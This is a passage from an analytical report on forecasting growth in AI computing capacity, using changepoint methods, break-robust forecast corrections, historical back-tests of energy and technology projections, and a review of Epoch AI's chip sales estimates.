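Chen and Liu tested the procedure on simulated series of 100 readings. In one set of series with an additive outlier of three standard deviations, the procedure detected the outlier 64% of the time at a critical value of 3.0, with 0.3 false alarms per series. Lowering the critical value to 2.25 raised detection to 89% and false alarms to 4.2 per series. Level shifts could be much harder to detect. In the same kind of series, the procedure found only 22% of level shifts of the same size at a critical value of 3.0. For series shorter than 100 readings, Chen and Liu recommend a critical value between 2.5 and 2.9 and advise trying more than one.

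### Tracking the time since the last change

A forecaster who receives one reading at a time can instead update a set of probabilities. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, base their method on the run length, the number of readings since the last changepoint. A changepoint is a date on which the parameters of the series changed. Nobody knows the true run length, so the method gives a probability to each possible value *r*. When a new reading *x* arrives:

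1. Compute p(*x* | *r*), the probability of the reading if the current run has length *r*, using only the data from that run.
2. For the case in which the run continues, set P(*r* + 1) = P(*r*) × p(*x* | *r*) × (1 − *H*).
3. For the case in which it ends, set P(0) to the sum of P(*r*) × p(*x* | *r*) × *H* over all *r*.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Make a forecast for each run length and average the forecasts, using the probabilities as weights.

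The hazard, *H*, is the chance of a changepoint at each step. If changes come every ten years on average, *H* is 0.1 a year.

Suppose growth has stayed near 2.5-fold a year for long enough that the rate is well known, and the logarithm of any new rate would come from a normal distribution centered on the logarithm of the old one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A year of 3.75-fold growth is then about eight times as likely under a new rate as under the old one. With *H* = 0.1, the probability that a new run began that year rises from 10% to 48%. A second year of 3.75-fold growth raises it to 90%, while a return to 2.5-fold growth lowers it to 11%.

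The result depends heavily on *H*. The 48% would fall to 30% with a hazard of 0.05 and rise to 67% with 0.2. The data eventually outweigh the choice of *H* in a long series, such as those Adams and MacKay used: thousands of measurements from a well, three years of daily share returns and a century of coal-mine explosions. Five years of quarterly compute estimates give only 20 readings. This simple version also doesn't model one-off jumps, so it can briefly misclassify a level shift as faster growth.

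### One surprise, three forecasts

Each of the three types of shift defined earlier implies a different forecast for next year:

| Type of shift | Calculation | Next year's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shock | 625 × 2.5 | about 1,560 |
| Level shift | 937.5 × 2.5 | about 2,340 |
| Slope change, to 3.75 times a year | 937.5 × 3.75 | about 3,520 |

A shortfall of the same proportion, to 417, would lead to forecasts of about 1,560, 1,040 or 690.

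The forecaster cannot tell the three cases apart from the reading alone and so needs prior weights, for which the cause of the surprise is the best guide. Deliveries brought forward from next year suggest a temporary gain, the release of a stockpile suggests a level shift, and a lasting rise in the rate at which suppliers add factories suggests a slope change. If the cause is unclear, the weights might be 25% for a temporary gain, 50% for a level shift and 25% for a slope change, which gives a mean forecast of about 2,440.

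Next year's reading updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose it scatters around each prediction with a standard deviation of σ in logarithms. For each type of shift,

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

where *d* is the logarithmic distance between the reading and that type's prediction. With σ = 0.15:

| Next year's reading | Temporary shock | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
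| 1,600 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 2,400 | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| 2,900 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| 3,500 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

One more observation is nearly enough to identify the type of change, unless it falls between two predictions. After a reading of 2,900, the forecast for the following year could still be 7,250 or almost 10,900, and swapping the prior weights for a level shift and a slope change would raise the probability of a slope change from 38% to 71%. Noisier data also leave more doubt. With σ = 0.3, the probability of a level shift after a reading of 2,400 is only 71%.

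Quarterly data can shorten the wait, but more for some questions than for others. If yearly σ is 0.15, quarterly σ in a random walk is 0.075. A temporary shock that reverses within a quarter differs from a level shift by 0.41, or 5.4 standard deviations, so the difference shows up almost immediately. A slope change adds only 0.10 a quarter, or 1.35 standard deviations. The evidence for it grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so it takes a full year to reach 2.7 standard deviations.

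### Correcting the forecast

A model that isn't revised after a level shift can repeat the same error. A trend line fitted to the old data still follows the old path, so each new reading is 50% above the forecast. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) assumes that every forecasting model is partly wrong and looks for ways to limit such runs of errors. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that even a model that described the past perfectly would make these repeated errors if the mean of the series moved.

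The oldest of these devices is intercept correction, which adds the latest residual to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = model forecast + latest residual

The effect of the correction depends on which series it is applied to. Applying it to the trend line for capacity multiplies the forecast of 1,560 by 1.5 and gives 2,340, the level-shift forecast. Applying it to the growth rate raises the rate from 2.5 to 3.75 and gives 3,520, the slope-change forecast. The choice of series therefore determines which type of shift the forecast assumes, even if the forecaster doesn't notice.

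A single formula covers all the cases:

next year's forecast = 937.5 × 2.5 × 1.5^*k*

Here *k* is −1 for a temporary shock, 0 for a level shift and 1 for a slope change. Values in between give partial corrections. Setting *k* to the probability of a slope change minus the probability of a temporary shock averages the logarithms of the three forecasts, weighted by probability. If those probabilities are 40% and 10%, *k* is 0.3 and the forecast is about 2,650.

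Correcting for the wrong type can produce a large error. If the shock was temporary, the slope-change forecast will be 2.25 times too high. The level-shift forecast can be wrong by a factor of at most 1.5, ignoring ordinary noise, so it is a reasonable starting point when the cause is unknown.

Differencing gives a similar result. For capacity, it forecasts growth using the latest growth rate instead of the average over the whole record, which is the same as adding the latest residual to the average-based growth forecast. A smoother version averages the last *r* growth rates. With *r* = 2, the growth forecast is the geometric mean of 2.5 and 3.75, or 3.06, and the forecast for next year's capacity is about 2,870.

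Using fewer growth rates makes the forecast error larger when nothing has changed. With *r* growth rates, the error variance from the previous section becomes σ² × (τ + τ²/*r*) for a forecast τ years ahead. Using only the latest growth rate instead of five raises it from 1.2σ² to 2σ² at one year and from 10σ² to 30σ² at five. Long forecasts therefore need stronger evidence of a slope change than short ones.

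Castle and colleagues measured the gains and losses on British economic data by fitting models to GDP from 1958 to 2007 and forecasting one quarter ahead through the recession, from 2008 to mid-2011. They scored the forecasts by root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. For annual GDP growth, intercept correction cut the error of a model based on past growth alone from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. Differencing a model that also included inflation and interest rates cut its error from 2.04 to 1.14.

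The same devices made unemployment forecasts worse for 2009 to 2014, when no shift occurred, raising the errors of the four main models by 22% to 43%. This comparison rests on only six yearly forecasts. Devices of this kind beat the uncorrected models in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (2015), by the same three economists, found that such devices reduce errors when the shift is large relative to the ordinary noise.

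### How much old data to keep

After a slope change, growth rates from before the change bias the estimate towards the old trend. Discarding them leaves few readings, so the new estimate is noisy. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the exact trade-off for a random walk whose drift changes once, which is the model used here for log capacity. If the estimation window holds the last *n* changes and *k* of them came after the break, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

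σ² × [1 + λ² × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)² + 1/*n*]

where λ is the change in drift divided by σ. The 1 comes from next period's shock, the middle term from bias and 1/*n* from estimation noise.

Suppose two quarters have passed since a possible break, and quarterly σ is 0.075. The table gives the expected squared error in units of σ²:

| Quarters in the window | Yearly growth still 2.5× | Growth rose to 3× | Growth rose to 3.75× |
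|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.53 |

If growth jumped to 3.75, the forecaster should use only the two new quarters, but if it rose to 3, even using the full five years works better than using the new quarters alone. The bias and noise terms both grow with the square of the horizon, so the best window is the same at longer horizons as long as the new growth rate lasts.

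In practice, forecasters know neither the size nor the date of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, find that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when the series has become noisier since. In their simulations, estimating the date of a large break and discarding all earlier data usually worked well. When the break was small, the estimated date was too unreliable, and averaging forecasts from many estimation windows did better. Even large breaks were hard to date near the end of the record. When one came after 75 of 100 readings, the standard test put it at reading 62 on average. Explicitly calculating the best trade-off generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because the calculation depended on poor estimates of both date and size.

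Averaging forecasts from different spans of the record avoids having to date the break. The forecaster estimates growth from the last two readings, the last three and so on up to the full record, then takes the mean of the resulting forecasts. The latest readings appear in every span, or window, so they carry the most weight. With 100 readings, ten of them after a break of one standard deviation (σ), Pesaran and Pick calculate that averaging all windows of five or more readings lowers the expected squared error from 1.82σ² to 1.51σ². Without a break, averaging raises the error by less than 0.01σ², although the increase would be larger in a record of 20 quarters. On weekly returns for 20 share-index futures, averaging also had the lowest error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

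### March 2020 as a test case

During the pandemic, economists had to decide how to treat data far outside any forecast band. The US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about 100 times its typical monthly change. Many forecasters used vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict several variables from the past values of all of them. Three months of extreme data could distort every coefficient in a VAR.

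In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) changed only the size of the shocks in a vector autoregression (VAR). They multiplied the shocks by a factor *s*, equal to 1 before March 2020, and estimated it from the data at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. They assumed that from June the excess over 1 would shrink by about 20% a month, a rate that forecasters could correct with later data. Once *s* is known, a forecaster can divide each month's data by its *s* and fit the model as usual. Since a month's weight is proportional to 1/*s*², April 2020 counted about 1/4,900 as much as a month before March 2020.

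They compared this with two simpler choices, using monthly data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices since 1988:

| Treatment of March to May 2020 | Estimated relationships | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as ordinary data | Explosive responses to a shock | Unreasonable |
| Drop | Close to those from the rescaled model | Similar overall, but with ranges that were too narrow |
| Keep and rescale | Stable | Wider ranges and a faster rebound in consumption |

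Dropping the pandemic data was therefore acceptable for estimating the model but not for stating how uncertain its forecasts were. The 2020 paper concluded that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it "may" do so. Schorfheide and Song recommended excluding March to June 2020. Cascaldi-Garcia, in *Pandemic Priors*, found it best to discount most, but not all, of the signal from those months.

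The same choice arises after a jump in compute. Suppose a forecaster has five yearly growth factors of 2.5 and one of 3.75. Counting all six equally raises the average to 2.67 and the five-year growth forecast by 40%. Dropping the odd year leaves the average at 2.5. Rescaling it with *s* = 2.7 gives 2.53, which raises the five-year forecast by only 6%. If half of the extra volatility carried over to the next year, the 90% range for that year would widen from a factor of 1.28 either way to about 1.58. Giving the newest year little weight is suitable if that year was exceptional, but wrong if growth has really moved to 3.75. In that case, the forecaster should return to the prior weights and the next reading.

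Lenza and Primiceri also knew when the pandemic began and that the readings were real, an advantage compute forecasters often lack.

### When the latest reading may be wrong

Castle and colleagues point out that a forecaster cannot tell from a single data point whether a surprise is a measurement error or a break, and that the two call for corrections in opposite directions. If the latest reading of 937.5 reflects a true level shift, next year's forecast should rise from 1,560 to 2,340. If the true value was 625, the forecast should not change, and intercept correction would carry the measurement error forward.

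Compute data contain errors nearly this large, as the 36% revision to the computing power of Google's chips showed. Forecasters should therefore calculate growth from a single edition of a dataset.

Data revisions may also cause the reported gains from correction to be overstated. The British GDP test used figures published in July 2011 for the whole period, whereas a forecaster in 2008 had only early estimates. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such estimates might make their devices less effective in practice. More frequent data and the pattern of later revisions can help distinguish a measurement error from a break, but usually only after a few more periods. Until then, a forecaster can include measurement error among the possible causes, with a prior weight, and make a smaller correction.

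## Back-tests of trend extrapolation in other technologies and in energy

How quickly forecasters should revise a forecast depends on how often trends break and by how much. The AI record is too short to show either, but other technologies have longer histories. Researchers have back-tested cost forecasts for dozens of them, and the United States government has compared decades of its energy projections with what happened.

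### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction about chips. Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every year or two. The general version is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, links progress to experience instead: cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As formulas:

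Moore: cost = *a* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright: cost = *b* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time and *x* is everything produced so far.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. For each year in turn, they fitted every law to only the earlier data, forecast the cost in all later years and compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

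Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the typical error grew by about 0.025 a year. If it starts at 0.2, for example, it reaches 0.45 after ten years, so the typical forecast goes from 4% off to 22% off. The choice of law mattered little, since differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. More complicated laws did no better, and one that combined Moore's and Wright's fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

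The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *w* × *g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

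Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. Suppose cumulative production has grown 25% a year while cost fell 10% a year. If that growth rises to 50%, Wright's law implies that cost will fall 17% a year, while Moore's law still implies 10%. The database held too few such cases to show which law forecasts cost better in them, so the back-test is least informative about sudden increases in production, the situation that matters most here.

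Forecasting cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year. That is the average rate since 2010, a starting date chosen because a statistical test found a break there. For AI compute, production is what the forecaster is trying to predict, so Wright's law can't supply the answer.

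### Errors by horizon

Farmer and Lafond ran a similar back-test with the random walk described earlier. They estimated each technology's drift from only five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The table shows error factors for three of the technologies, calculated with the formula that best matched their results. About a third of forecasts should be too high or too low by more than the factor shown.

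| Horizon | PVC plastic | Solar panels | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.07× | 1.18× | 1.30× |
| 5 years | 1.27× | 1.8× | 2.6× |
| 10 years | 1.5× | 2.9× | 5.5× |

The random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons. Errors kept shrinking as the estimation window grew from 4 years to 16, which is a reason to keep old data. The series contain several clear breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make short windows better on average. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

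### What the cost tests leave out

Both studies tracked unit costs, not the number of units available, so a shortage shows up in their data only if it raises the price. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, but the fit ranged from very good to rather poor, and they didn't test forecasts of production. Production also rarely fell much in their data, so the study is of little use for understanding downward shifts.

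The samples also favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excludes products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which those would be. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, gas pipelines, gas-fired power stations and nuclear power, whose cost rose about 14% a year over the period covered. The tests are therefore better evidence about chips than about the energy that runs them.

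### Shale gas

Energy agencies forecast quantities, so their records are a useful complement to back-tests of other technologies. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* and later compares them with outcomes. Its main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force, so the EIA doesn't present it as a prediction.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports an average error of 11% in projections of natural gas production across all editions since 1994. The standard deviation of the errors grew from 4% one year after the first projected year to 12% after five years and 21% after ten. The average error for gas prices was much larger, at 47%.

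These averages include the US shale gas boom, one of the largest supply surprises in modern energy. American gas production had stayed between about 18 and 20 trillion cubic feet a year since the mid-1990s. From around 2008, producers drilled longer horizontal wells and got better at fracturing the rock, which made shale gas cheap to extract. Production then grew faster than projected in nearly all of EIA's scenarios, according to the agency's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). In some years it exceeded even the scenario for unusually high supply.

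Successive editions show how slowly the projections caught up. The amounts are in trillion cubic feet, and the errors come from a comparison that EIA made in 2014:

| Edition | Projection for 2013 | Error | Projection for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 19.6 | −19% | 21.4 |
| 2008 | 19.4 | −20% | 20.0 |
| 2010 | 18.9 | −22% | 19.9 |
| 2011 | 21.7 | −11% | 23.5 |
| 2012 | 22.8 | −6% | 25.4 |
| 2013 | 24.0 | −1% | 26.9 |
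| Outcome | 24.3 | | over 30 |

The 2010 edition was the least accurate for 2013, even though it came out two years into the boom. It projected that production would fall every year from 2009 to 2013. The first large revision came in 2011, about three years after the boom began. By 2013 the near-term projections were accurate, but the long-term ones were still too low. In 2021 Americans consumed 30.3 trillion cubic feet of gas and the country was a net exporter, so production must have been higher than that. The 2013 edition's projection for 2021 was therefore at least 11% too low, and the 2010 edition's was at least a third too low.

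After a decade of near stagnation, production grew almost 4% a year from 2005 to 2013 and kept growing afterward, so this was a slope change. Each forecast revision raised the starting point more than the growth rate, which would have been right for a level shift (a one-time jump in production).

Simple extrapolation would have done better. Production grew 3.4% a year between 2005 and 2009, and continuing that rate would have given 23.6 for 2013, which is 3% too low. Even assuming no change after 2009 would have cut the error from 22% to 15%. These calculations use revised data, and the four-year window benefits from hindsight. A window starting in 1995 would have given an error of about 13%. Still, the latest production figures contained information that the agency's detailed model didn't use.

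Scepticism about the shale gas boom lasted well beyond its early years. The geologist David Hughes argued in 2014 and 2015 that the agency's shale gas projections were greatly overstated, as Resilience's *2016 Shale Gas Reality Check* (2016) recounts. But total gas production exceeded the agency's projections through at least 2021.

Imports were harder to project than production because they are the difference between two large numbers. The 2010 edition projected that consumption would exceed production by 2.7 trillion cubic feet in 2021, with imports filling the gap, but the country exported gas instead. The average error for net gas imports was 285%, partly because percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero. The oil projections missed a similar change. Every Reference case from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would import more petroleum than it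 exported through 2020, but EIA dates the switch to net exports to late 2019. Spare compute is hard to forecast for the same reason, since it is the difference between capacity and demand.

### Optical fibre

During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, both the capacity of cables and the traffic they carried jumped. Wavelength-division multiplexing let operators add capacity without laying new cable, because a single optical fibre could now carry many colours of light at once, each with its own stream of data. The first systems reached the market in 1996, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Early in 1998 the fastest commercial rate on one colour was 2.5 gigabits per second. Lucent, an equipment maker, promised a system by the end of that year with 40 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, which would give a fibre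 160 times the capacity of a single 2.5-gigabit channel.

Investors believed that traffic would fill it. The usual claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days or so, which means growing more than twelvefold a year. Hecht traces it to a 1996 report from the network company WorldCom. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated what the traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, had really been. The last two columns below continue their 1996 figure at the two growth rates:

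| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

After four years, the popular claim was more than a thousand times too high.

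The claim had been true for a while, though. Internet traffic doubled every year in the early 1990s and reached 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate it would have reached about 65 terabytes a month by the end of 1996, but the arrival of the web took it to about 1,500. Yearly doubling then resumed, so this was a level shift by a factor of about 23, though the 1994 figure leaves out a small amount of traffic on other networks. The mistake was to treat two years of exceptional growth as a permanent change of slope.

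Correcting the mistake took about four years. Growth had slowed by 1997, and Coffman and Odlyzko reported this in early 1998, but the consensus began to change only in early 2001. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. One reason for the delay was a lack of public data. As a monopoly, AT&T had published its traffic and capacity to persuade regulators to approve its plans. Once it had competitors, companies kept these figures secret, and Hecht notes that no carrier knew the total.

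A sanity check would have shown sooner that the claim was false. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people still connected by telephone modem, at about a hundredth of that speed.

Use also grew less than many people expected when capacity increased. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Traffic rose by less than a third, according to JANET's own statistics, although its press release described brisk use of the new capacity. On weekdays the share of capacity in use fell from nearly 60% to about 35%. The old link had been a bottleneck, but after the upgrade other limits soon held back traffic, such as slow servers and the time people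 take to adopt new applications.

Coffman and Odlyzko preferred to forecast traffic rather than capacity because they found little regularity in how capacity grew. Operators usually upgraded a link to the next standard size, which was about four times as large, so capacity stayed flat and then jumped. They forecast that traffic would keep doubling each year. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* gives Odlyzko's estimate for late 2002 as 300 gigabits per second, or just under 100,000 terabytes a month. Two more doublings from the end of 2000 would have given 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month, so the trend held for those two years, although both the 2000 and 2002 estimates came from Odlyzko.

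Their market forecast was less successful. They expected neither a glut nor a shortage of bandwidth, apart from short-term disturbances. But by late 2002 the country's average backbone traffic would have filled less than half of one fibre carrying 80 colours. Companies had borrowed heavily to build their networks, and many could no longer pay the interest. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that prices had fallen much more than the companies expected, while demand had risen less. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom and bust to changes in both technology and regulation, which made market forecasts very uncertain and very inaccurate.

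How much of the construction was excessive is still open to dispute. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that each American company owned from those it swapped with or leased from others. Expansion looks much more moderate without the swapped and leased routes, which are the only place the study finds excess. Part of the apparent boom therefore came from counting the same fibre in several companies' networks, much as rented AI chips can be counted in the totals of both owner and user.

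### Solar power

Solar power grew rapidly for decades, but during that time it went through a shortage of one input. Most solar panels need polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon that chipmakers also use. In the mid-2000s, demand from panel makers outgrew what polysilicon plants could produce. Polysilicon became very expensive, and panels stopped getting cheaper. New plants ended the shortage around 2009, and panel prices then fell steeply.

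Using data that ended in 2009, when costs were still above their long-term trend, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. The recent rise in costs had little effect on their fitted trend line, so their forecast started far below the last observed cost. A random walk would have started from that higher cost and carried it forward.

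In this case the trend line seems to have been the better choice, although it was the weaker method on average. Farmer and Lafond's new forecast, made from panel prices up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82, was consistent with the one from 2009. The shortage had affected the price only temporarily. Industry experts had expected this because the shortage came from a lack of factories and more were on the way.

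The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, underestimated solar installations for more than a decade. Its main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but actual installations kept rising. Nagy and colleagues estimated that solar production doubles roughly every three years. At that rate, yearly production after nine years is eight times as high as a flat forecast implies.

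American projections had the same bias. Over 2006–2021, the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) projections of solar generation were off by 46% on average, and four out of five were too low. One cause was that EIA assumed current laws would stay in force, so its projections let solar tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them. Panel prices also fell faster than EIA assumed. EIA dates its significant revisions of the renewable inputs to the years since 2015, about five years after solar growth began to exceed the projections.

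These errors had a standard deviation of only 12% five years out and 6% ten years out, but the average error was 46%. Standard deviation measures how much the errors differ from each other, and most of these were large misses in the same direction. An error band based on the standard deviation alone would have been much too narrow, so a back-test should also report the average signed error.

Forecasters expected growth in solar installations to slow, and it didn't. That error is enough to explain the underestimates, without any lasting change in the growth rate. Extrapolating the growth rate would have been more accurate.

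### Comparison with AI chips and power

| | Shale gas | Internet traffic | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Flat or falling production | Doubling every 100 days | Installations levelling off |
| Outcome | Growth of almost 4% a year | Doubling every year | Continued rapid growth |
| Size of error | 22% too low for 2013; at least a third for 2021 | Over 1,000 times too high after four years | US generation off by 46% on average, mostly too low |
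| Time to adjust | 3 years to the first large revision | About 4 years | About 5 years in the US |
| Type of shift | Slope change | Level shift | Temporary for price; no break needed for installations |

Each group of forecasters assumed the wrong type of shift, and they erred in both directions. A rule such as "trust the trend" would have improved forecasts of solar installations and of internet traffic after 1996, but it would have missed the start of the shale boom. These cases are famous, so they show how badly forecasts can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

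Polysilicon is the closest parallel to AI chips. Like high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, it was a specialised input made in plants that take years to build, and another industry competed for it. Its history suggests that such a shortage can end quickly once the plants built in response start production. Forecasts that treat the shortage as permanent will then be too low, though they may be too high if they assume that demand will absorb all the new supply.

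Multiplexing is more like a software gain such as speculative decoding, because it raised the capacity of cables already in the ground. The JANET link suggests that use may not rise in proportion to capacity. There is similar secrecy in AI, where companies disclose only part of their capacity and use. But much of the fibre had never been used, whereas AI developers in 2025 were still competing for scarce chips.

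Shale gas is the case least like chipmaking, because producers could apply a better drilling technique well by well, while a chip company can't add much advanced capacity without a new factory. It is more relevant to forecasting power supply, since gas fuels many American power stations and its supply can evidently exceed even an optimistic official scenario.

For electricity as a whole, the agency's record is fairly good. Its projections of total sales were off by 7% on average. Its projections of nuclear generation were off by only 4%, since existing plants run steadily for decades. The largest errors were for solar and coal, which changed fast. Projected coal generation was 49% too high on average. Like solar, data centres are a small, fast-growing part of a large, slow-changing system, so accurate projections of the total don't help much in predicting how much power data centres will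 get.

Slow revision would also cause larger errors in forecasts of AI compute, which grows much faster than gas production. If growth rose from 2.5-fold to threefold a year and forecasters took three years to notice, as they did with shale, their forecast for the third year would be 42% too low.

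## The measured record of AI compute and its breaks

The record of AI compute starts in 2022 and consists almost entirely of estimates. Chip companies publish their revenue but seldom the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates that number from revenue. Some of the breaks in the resulting series are real, and others come from how Epoch AI built it.

### How the sales series is built

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia:

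1. Take Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing products in each quarter and subtract 1–5% for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said about the mix on earnings calls.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

Prices are the least reliable part of the data. The estimated price of an H100 in 2023, for example, ranges from $27,000 to $35,000. Epoch AI estimates the price of Google's TPUs by adding the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies them, to an estimated production cost. The figures for Amazon come mainly from one company disclosure, and those for Huawei from outside analysts.

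Nvidia has once disclosed figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% too high, and 2.5 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are wider than these errors, running from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it.

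A constant error doesn't affect growth rates. If the assumed price is 20% too high every year, the number of chips is too low every year and growth comes out right. Errors that change over time are worse because they can create or hide a break:

- Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them by assuming steady sales within each one, which spreads a sudden jump over two calendar quarters.
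- The January 2026 edition has Amazon shipping 125,000 Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024 and 425,000 in each of the next two. The apparent jump on New Year's Day comes from splitting rough totals into equal parts.
- In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. That removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, or between 3% and 4% of the world total.

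The series also counts chips when they are delivered, which can hide delays in installing them. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's new racks reportedly delayed many installations by months (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Running capacity fell further behind sales than usual, but the sales figures show no dip.

### One surge and two growth rates

Adding up the chip-by-chip estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 gives the world's quarterly additions, in millions of H100e:

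| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| Second quarter | 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Third quarter | 0.07 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.9 | incomplete |

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that additions grew roughly sixfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, and that growth then slowed to roughly 2.5 times a year from 2024. In January, it had fitted one exponential trend to the whole period and got growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

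Over two years, annual growth of 3.3 times multiplies quarterly additions by 3.3² = 10.9, while annual growth of 2.5 times multiplies them by 2.5² = 6.25. Starting from 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, additions in the third quarter of 2027 would be 42 million H100e at the faster rate or 24 million at the slower one.

The newer rate is below the January interval. That interval measures how precisely the data determine the slope of a single line. It doesn't account for a change in slope, so a surge within the fitting window can make it badly misleading.

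The growth rate estimated from the January table depends heavily on which quarters are included. An ordinary regression on the complete quarters gives growth of 3.9 times a year. Including the incomplete quarters at both ends lowers this to 3.4, probably because Epoch AI had only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's sales for the last quarter. The same gap may partly explain the published 3.3. A fit that starts in 2024 gives 2.7. An older Epoch AI fit, for the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019, gave 2.3.

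Coverage also changes within the window, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the series only in 2024. They account for more than half of the rise between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and for 25% of the compute added in the latter quarter. Epoch AI expects little effect on the growth rate because these companies made up less than 10% of production by then, but that is their share of all compute sold up to that date, and Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly additions.

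### Was 2023 a level shift?

If the underlying growth rate of annual additions stayed at 2.5 times a year, the sixfold growth in 2023 was a level shift that raised additions to 2.4 times their old path. A forecaster who mistook it for a slope change, and so expected sixfold growth to continue, would have predicted that additions would grow 36-fold over the next two years, almost six times as much as the later rate implies.

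This reading is weakest on the growth rate before 2023. The older Nvidia fit of 2.3 is close to 2.5, but its window includes the surge, so growth before the surge was presumably slower. In the table, additions hardly grew during 2022, when Nvidia was about to replace its A100 with the H100. Part of the surge may therefore have been a recovery from a slow year, and the growth rate may also have risen somewhat. Overall, the change seems to have been mostly a level shift.

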